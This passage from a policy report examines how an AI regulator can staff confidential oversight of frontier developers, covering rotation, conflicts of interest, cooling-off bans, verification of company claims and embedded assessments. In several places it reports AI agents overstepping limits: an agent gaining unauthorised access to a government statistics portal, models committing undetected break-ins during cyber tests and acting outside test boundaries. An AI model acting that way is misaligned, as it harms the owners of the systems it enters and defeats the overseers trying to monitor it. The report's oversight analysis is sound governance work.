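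A small central group can restore some of this view by working from findings with sensitive details removed. After Calder's test in April, for example, the team monitoring Calder could report that a model had scored much higher on hacking than predicted. It could also report how soon the developer told officials and what the developer changed afterwards. The team would leave out the company's name, the exact date, the size of the training run and the training method. The central group could then see whether other developers had been surprised in the same way and whether they had reacted more cautiously.

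With only six developers, removing a company's name from a finding does not make it anonymous. A central official who follows the news may know that only one of them is training a large model. Sending the findings in quarterly batches and giving ranges instead of exact figures would make guessing harder, but the regulator should still assume that the central group can identify some companies. Its members should work under strict limits and should not meet developers. They could also work in something like the "clean rooms" used before mergers. Charnock and colleagues describe these as isolated spaces where companies share competitively sensitive information, with access logged and no material allowed out.

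A finding can also lose the detail needed for a fair comparison. Two developers may both report 80% on a hacking test, even though one counts a model's refusal as a success, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and the other counts it as a failure. The central group needs to know how each company counted refusals. That information rarely has much commercial value, so the teams can usually pass it on.

Urgent warnings can't wait for a quarterly batch. If Calder's team learns of a flaw that other developers probably share, it should tell a designated manager the same day, and the manager can warn the other companies without identifying Calder. They may still guess that the warning came from Calder's team, but that would do less harm than leaving the flaw unrepaired at five companies.

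### Uneven standards

Six teams that never see one another's work may come to expect different things of their developers. Calder's team might accept a monitoring plan that Morrow's team would reject, and neither company could find out.

Supervisors who follow the same rules can still apply different standards, and bank supervision is one of the few fields where the difference has been measured. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that each gave to the same bank, and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study compared separate agencies with different priorities, so teams in one office would probably diverge less.

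Differences can arise within one agency too. NRC OIG (2025), the nuclear regulator's inspector general, sampled public inspection reports from all four of the regulator's regions and found that inspectors gave inconsistent amounts of detail about the evidence behind their findings. Inspectors were supposed to list the documents they had "critically reviewed", but the NRC had not clearly defined the term and had given them little training on the requirement. The agency trained inspectors in all four regions in June 2025 and said it would add a definition to its manual.

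A common template for the AI teams would need similar care. Asking whether monitoring is "adequate" would produce six personal opinions. It would be better to ask what share of the model's internal activity the developer monitors, how quickly a person reviews a warning and what evidence the official has seen for both. Each team could then defend its conclusions to a reviewer from another team, who would read a stripped-down version and ask why the evidence was sufficient.

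The regulator could also test its teams' consistency without using confidential information. Once a year it could give all six teams the same invented model report and ask each to decide whether the developer had justified the risk. If four teams accepted the report and two rejected it, the teams could discuss where they disagreed. This suggestion is untested, and a team may be stricter with an invented company than with people it meets every month.

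### Familiarity and rotation

Officials assigned to one company have more time to grow sympathetic to it, though repeated disputes can make them hostile instead. The NRC guards against both. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom "from both partiality and antagonism" towards a plant's operator and its employees.

There is some evidence from factory audits that familiarity affects what inspectors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions and found that audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. These were private auditors working in a commercial market, so the result may not carry over to civil servants who supervise AI companies, but it suggests that sympathy is a practical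 concern as well as a theoretical one.

Regulators usually respond with rotation, moving officials to another company after a fixed period. The European Central Bank supervises each large bank through a joint team of its own and national staff, and normally appoints the team's coordinator for three to five years. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has normally limited the examiner in charge of a large bank to about five years.

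The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows longer postings, and its experience shows that a limit can be hard to keep. NRC (1997) reported that the average experience of its resident inspectors had fallen and that departures from the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. The commissioners had asked for advice on balancing objectivity against expertise. The NRC limited postings to seven years from 1997 until September 2025, when it raised the limit to ten.

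The reason was that inspectors live near their plants, and forcing them to move at least every seven years made posts hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*). *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners agreed and also approved up to three years of full-time remote work for inspectors at the end of a posting. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices still fell below 90% of their planned staff in 2025, although this was an improvement on earlier years.

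The NRC's staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer postings. That may be right, but the check the commissioners ordered will measure how the changes affect recruitment and retention, not whether inspectors find fewer faults in their ninth year than in their second. The agency had also weakened the seven-year limit before the commissioners raised it. Its 2024 guidance allowed exceptions, partly for efficiency, while another part of its manual still set a firm maximum. The inspector general found that such inconsistency could damage confidence in the regulator and create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

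The NRC rotates its inspectors and also has managers check their objectivity. A manager is supposed to watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. The manager considers, among other things, whether the inspector checks the operator's information independently and gives a balanced account of the plant. Managers also ask operators for feedback. An AI regulator should treat such feedback carefully, because a developer may praise an official for being easy to deal with.

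Resident inspectors must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, which gives them something to compare their own plant with. An AI regulator that assigned each official to a single model could not copy this, because Calder's official would learn at Morrow what the rule is meant to keep from them. Officials could study published reports or invented cases instead, but they would learn less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that when evaluators work inside a company, colleagues who work outside it should periodically review their findings. At a regulator, someone outside the team assigned to that developer could do this using the stripped-down findings.

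Rotation is easier for an AI regulator in one respect, because its officials can change developers without moving house. But the new official will not know which of Calder's past predictions proved wrong or which promises it kept late. At the fuel facilities, the NRC typically plans for about three months of overlap between the outgoing and incoming inspectors, although sudden departures often make this impossible. It normally doesn't send inspectors back to a facility where they have served.

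Three years would be long enough for an official to follow several models and see whether the company's predictions came true, while ten would be too long in an industry that changes as fast as AI. With three-year terms, a team of four would lose one person every nine months, so the other three could preserve most of the team's knowledge. A three-month overlap between each departing official and their replacement would require the equivalent of two extra people across the six teams, bringing the total from 24 to 26.

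Rotation can also expose one developer's secrets to another, which single-model assignment is meant to prevent. An official who moves straight from Calder to Morrow still knows Calder's current secrets and can let them slip in the first meeting. The regulator should therefore leave a gap between the two assignments. After a year in a post without access to developers' secrets, such as writing public guidance or templates, most of the release dates and compute plans the official knew would be out of date, though some training methods may stay valuable for longer.

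If officials spend three years in a team and then a year elsewhere, the regulator would need eight people in posts outside the teams at any time to keep 24 in them. These eight would be doing useful work, so they would not be purely an added cost, but a small regulator may not have enough suitable posts. It could shorten the year away for an official whose knowledge has already become public. Before any move, the official and a manager from the old team should list the secrets that are still sensitive and keep that list from the new team.

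## Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

Most people who could question a frontier developer's engineers on equal terms work for such a company, have worked for one, or could earn far more at one than at a regulator. A regulator that hires none of them will struggle to understand what developers tell it in meetings. If it hires them without conditions, some may feel loyal to their former employer or hope for a later job with a developer.

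### Pay and recruitment

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, using a special allowance to exceed normal civil service pay. OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising research posts in San Francisco at more than $300,000, not counting shares, which can be worth more than the salary. When the AI Office first recruited technology specialists in 2024, basic pay started at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances.

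Both bodies have still grown. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, including a chief scientist who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Agence Europe counted 140 staff at the AI Office in 2026, before the office's expansion that August. These totals include people who never meet a developer, because the AI Office also enforces other parts of the AI Act.

Governments struggle to recruit AI experts for reasons beyond pay. *Certified Safe* reports that about 15% of Americans work in government, but only about 9% of people with doctorates and 5% of those with doctorates in AI. It cites a 2020 survey in which AI PhDs ranked government below universities and industry for career growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their research interests. Background checks may also put off some candidates. The figures predate the recent rise in AI salaries, so the gap has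 probably widened.

The same proposal gives three reasons for optimism about staffing: few of the largest models are in development at any one time, academics can help on particular projects, and a regulator builds up private knowledge about past models that no single company has. That knowledge could attract curious engineers, though less so if the regulator lets each of them see only one developer's work. The knowledge also makes officials valuable to the companies they might join next.

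A staff shortage is itself a conflict-of-interest problem. According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, understaffed regulators depend more on the companies they supervise for information and even personnel. A rule strict enough to leave half the posts empty could therefore increase the industry's influence.

### Arriving from industry

When an engineer leaves an AI developer to join the regulator, the regulator usually keeps them away from that developer's files for a year or more, because they may feel loyal to former colleagues or reluctant to criticise a system they helped build.

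Assigning the engineer to Morrow instead could expose Calder's secrets in meetings. A rule written only against favouritism would thus put the recruit where they could harm Calder most. For the first year, such recruits could write test questions, train colleagues and draft public guidance. They would contribute much of their general expertise without meeting any developer, but the regulator would have to wait to use the skill it probably wanted most, the ability to tell when an engineer is avoiding a question.

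Secondments are harder to justify. A seconded expert works for the government for a limited time and then returns to an employer that may have paid them throughout. Von Knebel describes British and Singaporean schemes of this kind, and a Canadian one that aims to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service. Such schemes may work well for general policy, but in confidential monitoring, a person on loan from a developer would have a reason to favour it and would return to it knowing its rivals' secrets. Universities and companies outside the AI industry are safer sources of secondees, provided the regulator asks secondees about their consulting work and research funding.

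### Shares and other interests in office

An official who owns shares in Calder gains when the regulator treats Calder gently, and one who owns shares in its rival Morrow may gain when the regulator treats Calder harshly. The rule therefore has to cover shares in rivals, and it should also cover shares in large investors and suppliers whose fortunes depend on a developer.

The EU Staff Regulations forbid officials to keep or acquire interests in companies under their institution's authority if these could impair their independence. In the United States, a criminal statute bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their financial interests, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and forbids many employees to own shares in companies on a list it maintains.

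A list would suit AI supervision because it would cover so few companies. But engineers often receive part of their pay in shares of private companies, which they can sell only at certain times and which the employer may be able to take back. *Certified Safe* notes that employees fear losing these shares if they report dangerous practices. An official who still holds them has a similar reason to avoid annoying the company.

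A regulator should therefore require recruits to sell their shares before they see confidential information about any developer. If the company does not yet allow a sale, the recruit can start in a post without that access. Handing the shares to a trustee doesn't help much, because the official still knows that the shares' value depends on Calder.

Disclosure covers interests that an official can't sell, such as a partner's job. Before US audit firms accept a client, and every year afterwards, they must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence (Charnock et al.). Charnock and colleagues favour disclosure and case-by-case management over excluding everyone who has had ties to a frontier developer, because the pool of experts is so small. Somebody must still act on what officials disclose. An official who monitors Calder should move to another team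 if their partner takes a job there, even if they reported it promptly.

### Favours and secrets

Banning officials from joining the company they supervised guards against favours, but protecting that company's secrets requires a ban on joining its rivals. Suppose an official resigns after monitoring a developer, Calder, for three years. If Calder hires them, they may have accepted weak answers during those years in the hope of a job. If a rival, Morrow, hires them, they had little reason to favour Morrow while in office, but they can tell its engineers what Calder is planning.

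Under the US rule for bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), certain senior examiners may not accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of a bank they examined, or of the company that controls it, for one year after leaving government. The rule does not stop them from joining a competing bank during that year. It applies to people who held the senior examiner role for at least two of their last twelve months in office. An examiner who breaks it can face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry for up to five years.

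Charnock and colleagues cite this rule as similar to their suggestion that outside evaluators wait before joining a competitor of the developer they assessed. The comparison is misleading because the bank rule lets examiners join a competitor without waiting. The rule is a better precedent for their other suggestion, a waiting period before joining the assessed developer itself. Unrestricted moves to competitors matter less in banking, where an examiner learns mainly about one bank's finances and controls, than in AI, where an official may learn how to train a better model.

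Calder would also benefit from hiring the official who supervised it, because that official knows which of Calder's claims the regulator doubts, how the regulator ranks Calder against other companies and whether it is considering a formal investigation. A ban on joining Calder therefore protects the regulator's confidential information as well as its integrity.

An AI regulator needs both bans. Because there are only six to ten leading developers, the bans keep a departing official out of almost the whole industry until they expire.

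### What studies of the revolving door found

Research on officials who move to industry is mixed, and all of it comes from fields other than AI. Some of it suggests that officials favour future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted about 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers, and it was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The resulting patents were also of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them.

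*The Dynamics of the "Revolving Door" on the FCC* (Cohen, 1986) examined votes at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. Commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year. Von Knebel reads this as a sign that explicit exchanges may occur as departure approaches. It could also mean that commissioners whose views had shifted towards the industry were the ones who wanted to work there.

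Other studies find that the prospect of an industry job can make officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, which fits the idea that they were demonstrating their skill. However, the study found some evidence of leniency among those based in Washington.

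*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large sample of published CVs and found that more people left American bank regulators for private employers when enforcement was intense. One would expect the opposite if banks mainly rewarded leniency. The study suggests that banks hire people who understand complicated rules, which gives officials a reason to learn the rules well and perhaps also to make them more complicated.

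Confidential AI monitoring resembles the patent office more than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every law firm can see a government lawyer win a difficult case, but only Calder sees an official ask it an excellent question in a closed meeting. If that official covers no other company, Calder is the only potential employer that has seen their work. It may want to hire someone tough and competent, but it can just as easily reward someone pleasant, and nobody outside will know which it did. The benefits found at the Securities and Exchange Commission may therefore be smaller in confidential monitoring.

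These studies compare officials who took industry jobs with other officials. They don't test whether a one-year ban changes how officials behave, and a ban could weaken both incentives because it delays the rewards for expertise and for favours. The final-year pattern does support an extra rule that would be easy to adopt. An official who begins talking to a developer about a job should report it the same day and lose access to that developer's files and its rivals' files.

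### The EU's test for outside experts

The Commission can have independent experts evaluate models on its behalf and can choose them from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 members according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Many such experts have worked for developers or received money from them, or may want to do so later.

In its draft rules of March 2026, the Commission proposed checking whether an expert had contracts with the provider in the 12 months before the evaluation, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Commission would also check for shared ownership, management, staff or resources.

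Uuk (2026) criticised this test on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He pointed out that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and advisory roles, even those without pay or a formal contract. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years, and both agencies publish the declarations. The Commission's draft mainly covered contracts, so it could miss research funding, a seat on an advisory board or free access to a developer's computers. It also did not require experts to declare their interests.

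The European Commission changed its test of experts' independence in the final act of July 2026. It now considers an expert's contracts with any provider, not only the one under evaluation, over "at least" the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests, and the Commission may end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission will dismiss the expert in response only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria, and even then it may keep them.

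The Commission must take past ties into account, but no particular tie automatically excludes an expert. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before, which could count against the most experienced people in a small field. The articles on experts do not restrict the jobs experts may take afterwards. An expert could finish evaluating Calder's model and join Morrow the following week. The expert would still be bound by professional secrecy, but those articles would not require them to tell the Commission about the move.

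Outside lawyers and advisers who read the Commission's confidential file for an accused company must report any later job with that company or another in the same markets. This duty lasts until three years after the investigation ends, but it does not ban them from taking such jobs. They must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents. The experts who examine the model itself have no such reporting duty, though the Commission could have asked at least as much of them.

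Uuk proposed stricter limits with a delayed start. Until 2 August 2028, people could come straight from a developer to evaluate models if they had cut all ties. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. A tie between 12 and 36 months old would count only if it was with the provider under evaluation, and would not necessarily disqualify the expert. For example, an engineer who left Calder on 1 September 2028 could not evaluate any provider's model for a year, and the Commission would consider the tie in evaluations of Calder's models until September 2031.

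The delay makes sense given the shortage of experts, but it removes the limits on past ties while the Commission is setting its first precedents. No formal rule would stop an expert who left Calder last month from judging Calder's model. A narrower exception would let recent employees work on other companies' cases but not their former employer's.

Uuk also proposed that evaluators should wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job or forming other ties with any provider, including rivals of the company they evaluated. He wanted the rule to apply from the start. The Commission did not include it in the final rules on experts.

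### Rules for departing officials in Brussels and London

Permanent officials of the Commission are subject to the EU Staff Regulations instead. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution before they take a job. If the job relates to their work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, the job is treated as approved. Senior officials are also, in principle, barred for 12 months from lobbying their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for.

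These provisions could keep an official who monitored Calder from working at either Calder or Morrow, but only if someone decides, case by case and within six weeks, that the job would create a conflict. If an AI Office wants a predictable rule, it could publish in advance how it will use this discretion, so that recruits know what restrictions they are accepting.

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants and are subject to the government's business appointment rules. These normally apply for two years after senior civil servants leave and one year after more junior ones do. Junior officials need permission to take a new job if, among other things, they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. The rules therefore cover the risk to secrets, which the American bank rule does not. The department can impose a waiting period or set conditions,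 such as a ban on lobbying the government.

British authorities have often preferred conditions to waiting periods. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, about 15 months after leaving office. The advisory committee that reviewed such appointments let him accept provided, among other conditions, that he did not lobby the government for the companies until two years after he left office. The committee closed the same month and passed its work to other bodies. Lobbying conditions limit influence over former colleagues, but they would not stop an engineer who joined a developer from using what they had learned about a rival's training methods.

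| Rule | Who it covers | Period | Joining the supervised company | Joining a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | Certain senior examiners | 1 year after leaving | Banned | Allowed |
| EU Staff Regulations | EU officials | 2 years after leaving | Institution may forbid it | Institution may forbid it |
| UK business appointment rules | Civil servants | Normally 1 or 2 years after leaving | May require a wait or conditions | May require a wait or conditions |
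| EU rules on evaluations | Outside experts who evaluate models | At least 12 months before the evaluation | No limit on later jobs | No limit on later jobs |
| Uuk's proposal | The same experts | 12 months after appointment | Banned | Banned |

### How long a ban should last

A ban that protects secrets should last until most of them are out of date. If a secret loses half its value every h months, the value left after t months is

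V(t) = V₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

where V₀ is its value on the day the official last had access to it. With a half-life of four months, half is left after four months, a quarter after eight and one eighth after a year. Four months is an assumption. Nobody has measured how quickly AI developers' secrets lose value, and the answer changes a great deal with the rate.

Real secrets rarely lose value this smoothly. A release date, for example, loses its value all at once. The formula makes more sense as an average over many secrets, each with the same monthly chance of becoming public or being discovered by a rival. A half-life of four months corresponds to a chance of about 16% a month. After a year, seven out of eight such secrets have lost their value, and the remaining one may be worth as much as it was at the start.

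A longer ban also costs more, so the regulator needs a way to decide how long it should last. Suppose that a leak on the day of departure would cost Calder €10 million, that the official has a 5% chance of revealing the secret at a new employer, and that each month of the ban costs €10,000 in paid leave. The expected loss from an immediate move is €500,000. Extending the ban by a month is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than €10,000. The last column of the table shows the point at which a further extension is no longer worthwhile.

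| Assumed half-life | Value left after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Ban worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13% | 2% | Under 0.1% | 8 months |
| 4 months | 35% | 13% | 2% | 12 months |
| 8 months | 59% | 35% | 13% | 17 months |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% | 18 months |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% | 13 months |
| 48 months | 92% | 84% | 71% | None |

The longest-lasting secrets do not justify the longest bans. If a training method will stay valuable for many years, a one-year ban achieves little, and it is better to limit who learns the method in the first place. The length of the ban also depends on the assumed loss. If the secret is worth €20 million instead of €10 million, the ban grows by one half-life, so with a four-month half-life it rises from about 12 months to 16.

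On these assumptions, a one-year cooling-off period is a reasonable default for officials joining a rival developer, and 18 months could suit the few who know important training methods. The calculation leaves out the recruits a ban would deter, which is a reason to prefer the lower end of this range.

The formula does not cover how long to ban an official from joining the company they supervised. That depends on how long Calder would keep a job open as a reward. A job promised for 12 months' time is probably worth much less than one promised for next week, but there is no measurement to confirm this. Using the same period for both bans would at least be simple, and Calder's official could not avoid the ban by joining a partner company that counts as neither.

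### Lost recruits and paid leave

A cooling-off period is in effect a pay cut for anyone who hopes to return to industry. Suppose an engineer could earn €300,000 a year at a developer and serves the regulator for three years. An unpaid ban of one year costs them €300,000, or €100,000 per year of service. If the regulator pays them €120,000 during the ban, the cost falls to €60,000 per year of service. Many would still refuse the job, especially those who recently left a developer and know what they could earn by going back.

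A ban that covers only jobs at developers would not deter career officials or academics who plan to return to a university. The regulator would therefore have fewer staff from the companies and more from universities and government. This might reduce industry influence, but it would also leave the regulator with less recent knowledge of how developers work.

Paid leave is affordable at this scale. If six of 24 officials left for developers each year, paying each €120,000 would cost €720,000, a fifth of the €3.6 million that the teams would cost. The regulator would have to require a written job offer first, or officials with no plans to join a developer could claim a year's salary. Even then, some might seek an offer just to get the leave.

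The developer must not be allowed to pay the examiner during the cooling-off period instead. Morrow would be willing to keep a future employee on its payroll for a year, and that employee would then have a strong reason to start helping it early. The American bank rule prevents this by banning examiners from accepting such pay, even if they would not start work until later.

The regulator can save much of the expense by counting the ban from the day an official last has access to the company's confidential information. An official who spends the year between two teams in a post without such access would have served the ban by the end of that year. The bank rule has a similar effect, since it does not apply to an examiner who spent nearly all of the last year on other work. This works only if officials give long notice or the regulator moves them on a fixed schedule, because someone who resigns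 suddenly would still have to take leave.

### Enforcing a ban

A ban on taking a particular job is easier to enforce than a duty of secrecy. The regulator can find out where a former official works, often from the official's own public profile, but it will rarely know what they tell their new colleagues. The ban also needs a penalty that matters to someone who may be earning several times their old salary. The EU can discipline former officials, including by withholding part of their pension, but an engineer who leaves Brussels after three years has usually not yet earned a pension.

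OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, wherever the contract was signed. A British or European regulator that relies on a cooling-off clause in an employment contract may therefore be unable to enforce it in California's courts. A ban in a US federal statute would not have this weakness.

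California's policy also raises a question of fairness, because Calder's own engineers can usually move to Morrow at once, taking far more detailed knowledge than any official has. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators under strong restrictions could, in some respects, pose less risk to a developer's secrets than its employees do. Developers who demand very long bans for officials should have to explain why they need more protection from a regulator than from their own staff. Their best answer is that a company chooses its employees and can pay them to stay, but cannot choose who supervises it.

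A regulator could enforce a cooling-off period more effectively by placing a duty on developers, which have offices, revenue and a continuing need for good relations with it. The law could forbid a developer to hire or pay a former official during that period and fine it for doing so. Developers should not arrange this among themselves, because competition authorities treat agreements not to hire one another's staff as illegal restrictions on the labour market.

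Until such a law exists, the AI Office could extend the three-year reporting duty for outside advisers to its own officials and experts. Reporting a new job takes a few minutes and deters hardly anyone from public service. If Morrow later launched something very similar to Calder's unreleased work, the record would show whether anyone had moved between the regulator and Morrow in the meantime. Investigators could use it to decide whom to question, though it could not prove a leak.

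## How a regulator can check what it is told

An official with no ties to Calder can still leave a meeting misinformed, because Calder chooses which results to present and which engineers to send. Officials who have only the company's account may notice contradictions in it but will often miss what it leaves out.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the reporting portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, and the prime minister made this public only on 23 September, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and for notifying the government late, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

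A company may omit a fact without meaning to hide it, because it considers the fact unimportant or does not know it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic at first did not detect the break-ins that its models committed during cybersecurity tests. If an official had asked about such incidents at the time, the company could have given an honest but wrong answer. A regulator therefore has to check what the company knows as well as whether it is honest.

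### Checks on the company's account

The easiest check is to compare what Calder says now with what it said before. Officials can compare the predictions in their meeting records with what happened. For example, Calder released Model A two months before the date it gave them in July. One change like this means little, because plans change. If officials regularly learn bad news about Calder's models only after release, they should ask for more evidence next time. They can also compare Calder's account with its public statements and with complaints from its customers. These comparisons take a few hours and require no legal powers, but they will not catch a company that leaves out the same fact every time.

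The next step is to ask for the records behind a claim, such as test transcripts, activity logs and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues point out that these can show whether a company tested a safeguard only against weak attacks or overlooked part of it. Officials should choose which records to read, because a company that selects them can leave out the awkward ones. If a fault affects a share p of a model's outputs and officials read n outputs at random, their chance of seeing it at least once is

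P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The Code of Practice requires a minimum of five random samples per evaluation, which is a weak check. Five samples would reveal a fault that occurs in one output in ten only 41% of the time, and a fault that occurs in one in a hundred only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault, officials would need to read about 300 outputs. These figures assume that the selection is random and that the reader recognises the fault.

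Providing records also burdens the company. Its staff have to find them and remove personal data, and its lawyers may worry that a court could later order their disclosure. If the company refuses, officials can make a formal request for information, but the company cannot hand over logs it never kept.

Interviews with staff below management can fill some of these gaps. The engineers who run a safeguard often know things about it that nobody has written down, including where they think it is weak. Officials should pick the interviewees themselves, speak to them without their managers present and ask two people the same questions separately. Employees may still hold back out of loyalty or fear, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

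When enforcement began, AP reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. However, the AI Act's articles on supervising models do not expressly give it that power, so Calder could probably refuse a routine interview about Model A.

### Reports from employees

An employee can also contact the regulator without the company's knowledge. The EU's AI Office has a channel for this, which accepts reports about AI models and a company's internal governance, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. The office advises people who use the channel and keeps them informed, and it can open an investigation if the company may have broken the AI Act.

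Since August 2026 the office has also been able to protect people from retaliation if they had reasonable cause for their report. Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers, adds that staff in the United States can use the channel but the office cannot protect them. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that the Congress elected in November 2026 might pass protections for AI staff with large majorities in both parties, though he is less sure of this than of support for other measures.

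Officials have to follow up an employee's report without revealing who made it. Suppose an engineer tells the AI Office that nobody at Calder reviews safety alerts at weekends. If an official asks Calder about weekend alerts the next morning, the company may work out who told the regulator. The official could instead request the alert records for a whole month, or put the same question to all the developers the regulator supervises. An employee may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so officials should treat a report as a reason to look for evidence.

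### Testing the model under Article 92

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside tests of its models help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, where member states are represented. The first is to assess compliance, if the office has requested information and not received enough. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground covers only the most capable models, but the article does not require the office to request information first.

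The implementing regulation of July 2026 spells out what the European Commission can demand. Access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which evaluators' software sends tasks to the model
- internal access, source code and model weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators use it
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

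The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot routinely demand the whole list. It must issue a decision that states the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that the provider cannot offer a connection too slow for serious testing. The provider must not impose any constraint that materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

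Developers had expected most of this, because the draft of March 2026 already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. It also included employee-level access, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text kept all of these, but gave companies more time to defend themselves by raising the minimum period for answering the Commission's preliminary findings from 14 days to 21. The draft would also have let the Commission make a provider remove tools that log the Commission's access, whereas the final text only lets it have them disabled.

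AI Office staff can run the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. It can find them through public procurement or an open call, which it may use to build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. A standing list would save time when a release is a few weeks away, but the Commission would still need to recheck the experts' independence and security before each appointment.

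If a test result shows an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight.

Testing carries its own risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. A regulator that tests dangerous abilities therefore needs a secure place to do it and people who can stop the model quickly.

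Officials also learn little from a test about how the developer runs and monitors the model. They may learn that Model A can break into a server, but not whether Calder would notice if it tried. That depends on the tools Calder gives the model, the permissions it has that week and the people who read the alerts. A developer could build a copy of this environment for outside testers, but Charnock and colleagues note that it is hard to verify whether the copy matches the real one. The Commission's right to infrastructure access may help, but the implementing regulation's access rules cover the model and its technical systems, and do not mention attending meetings or reading staff messages.

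### Two pilots inside developers

Embedded assessments are meant to cover what external tests miss. By the autumn of 2026, two had taken place at frontier developers, both with the company's agreement. Charnock and colleagues describe both, and METR reports the same duration and staffing as they do for the first.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 |
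| Purpose | Pilot test of part of the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Investigation of how agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident |
| Evaluators | One METR staff member | A small team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days on site, after an initial plan for two |
| Access | A subset of the monitoring systems | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and answers from staff |
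| Stated limits | Covered few systems, with a follow-up only tentatively planned | No use of the model involved and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |

The OpenAI investigation grew because the evaluators needed to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They asked how OpenAI had put the data together and requested a more complete set of transcripts. They still could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage alone.

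The pilots show that a developer can let outsiders work on its premises and that the work can be useful. They are weak evidence about routine supervision, because Anthropic agreed to a small trial on a narrow subject and OpenAI let outsiders in after a public failure. Neither case shows what happens when evaluators stay for a year or when the company would prefer them to leave.

### Seven design questions

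In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues published the most complete plan so far for making such assessments routine. They worked through seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle, focusing on the risks of companies using AI models in their own research and operations.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | All three as a minimum |
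| How should they gather information? | Technical systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
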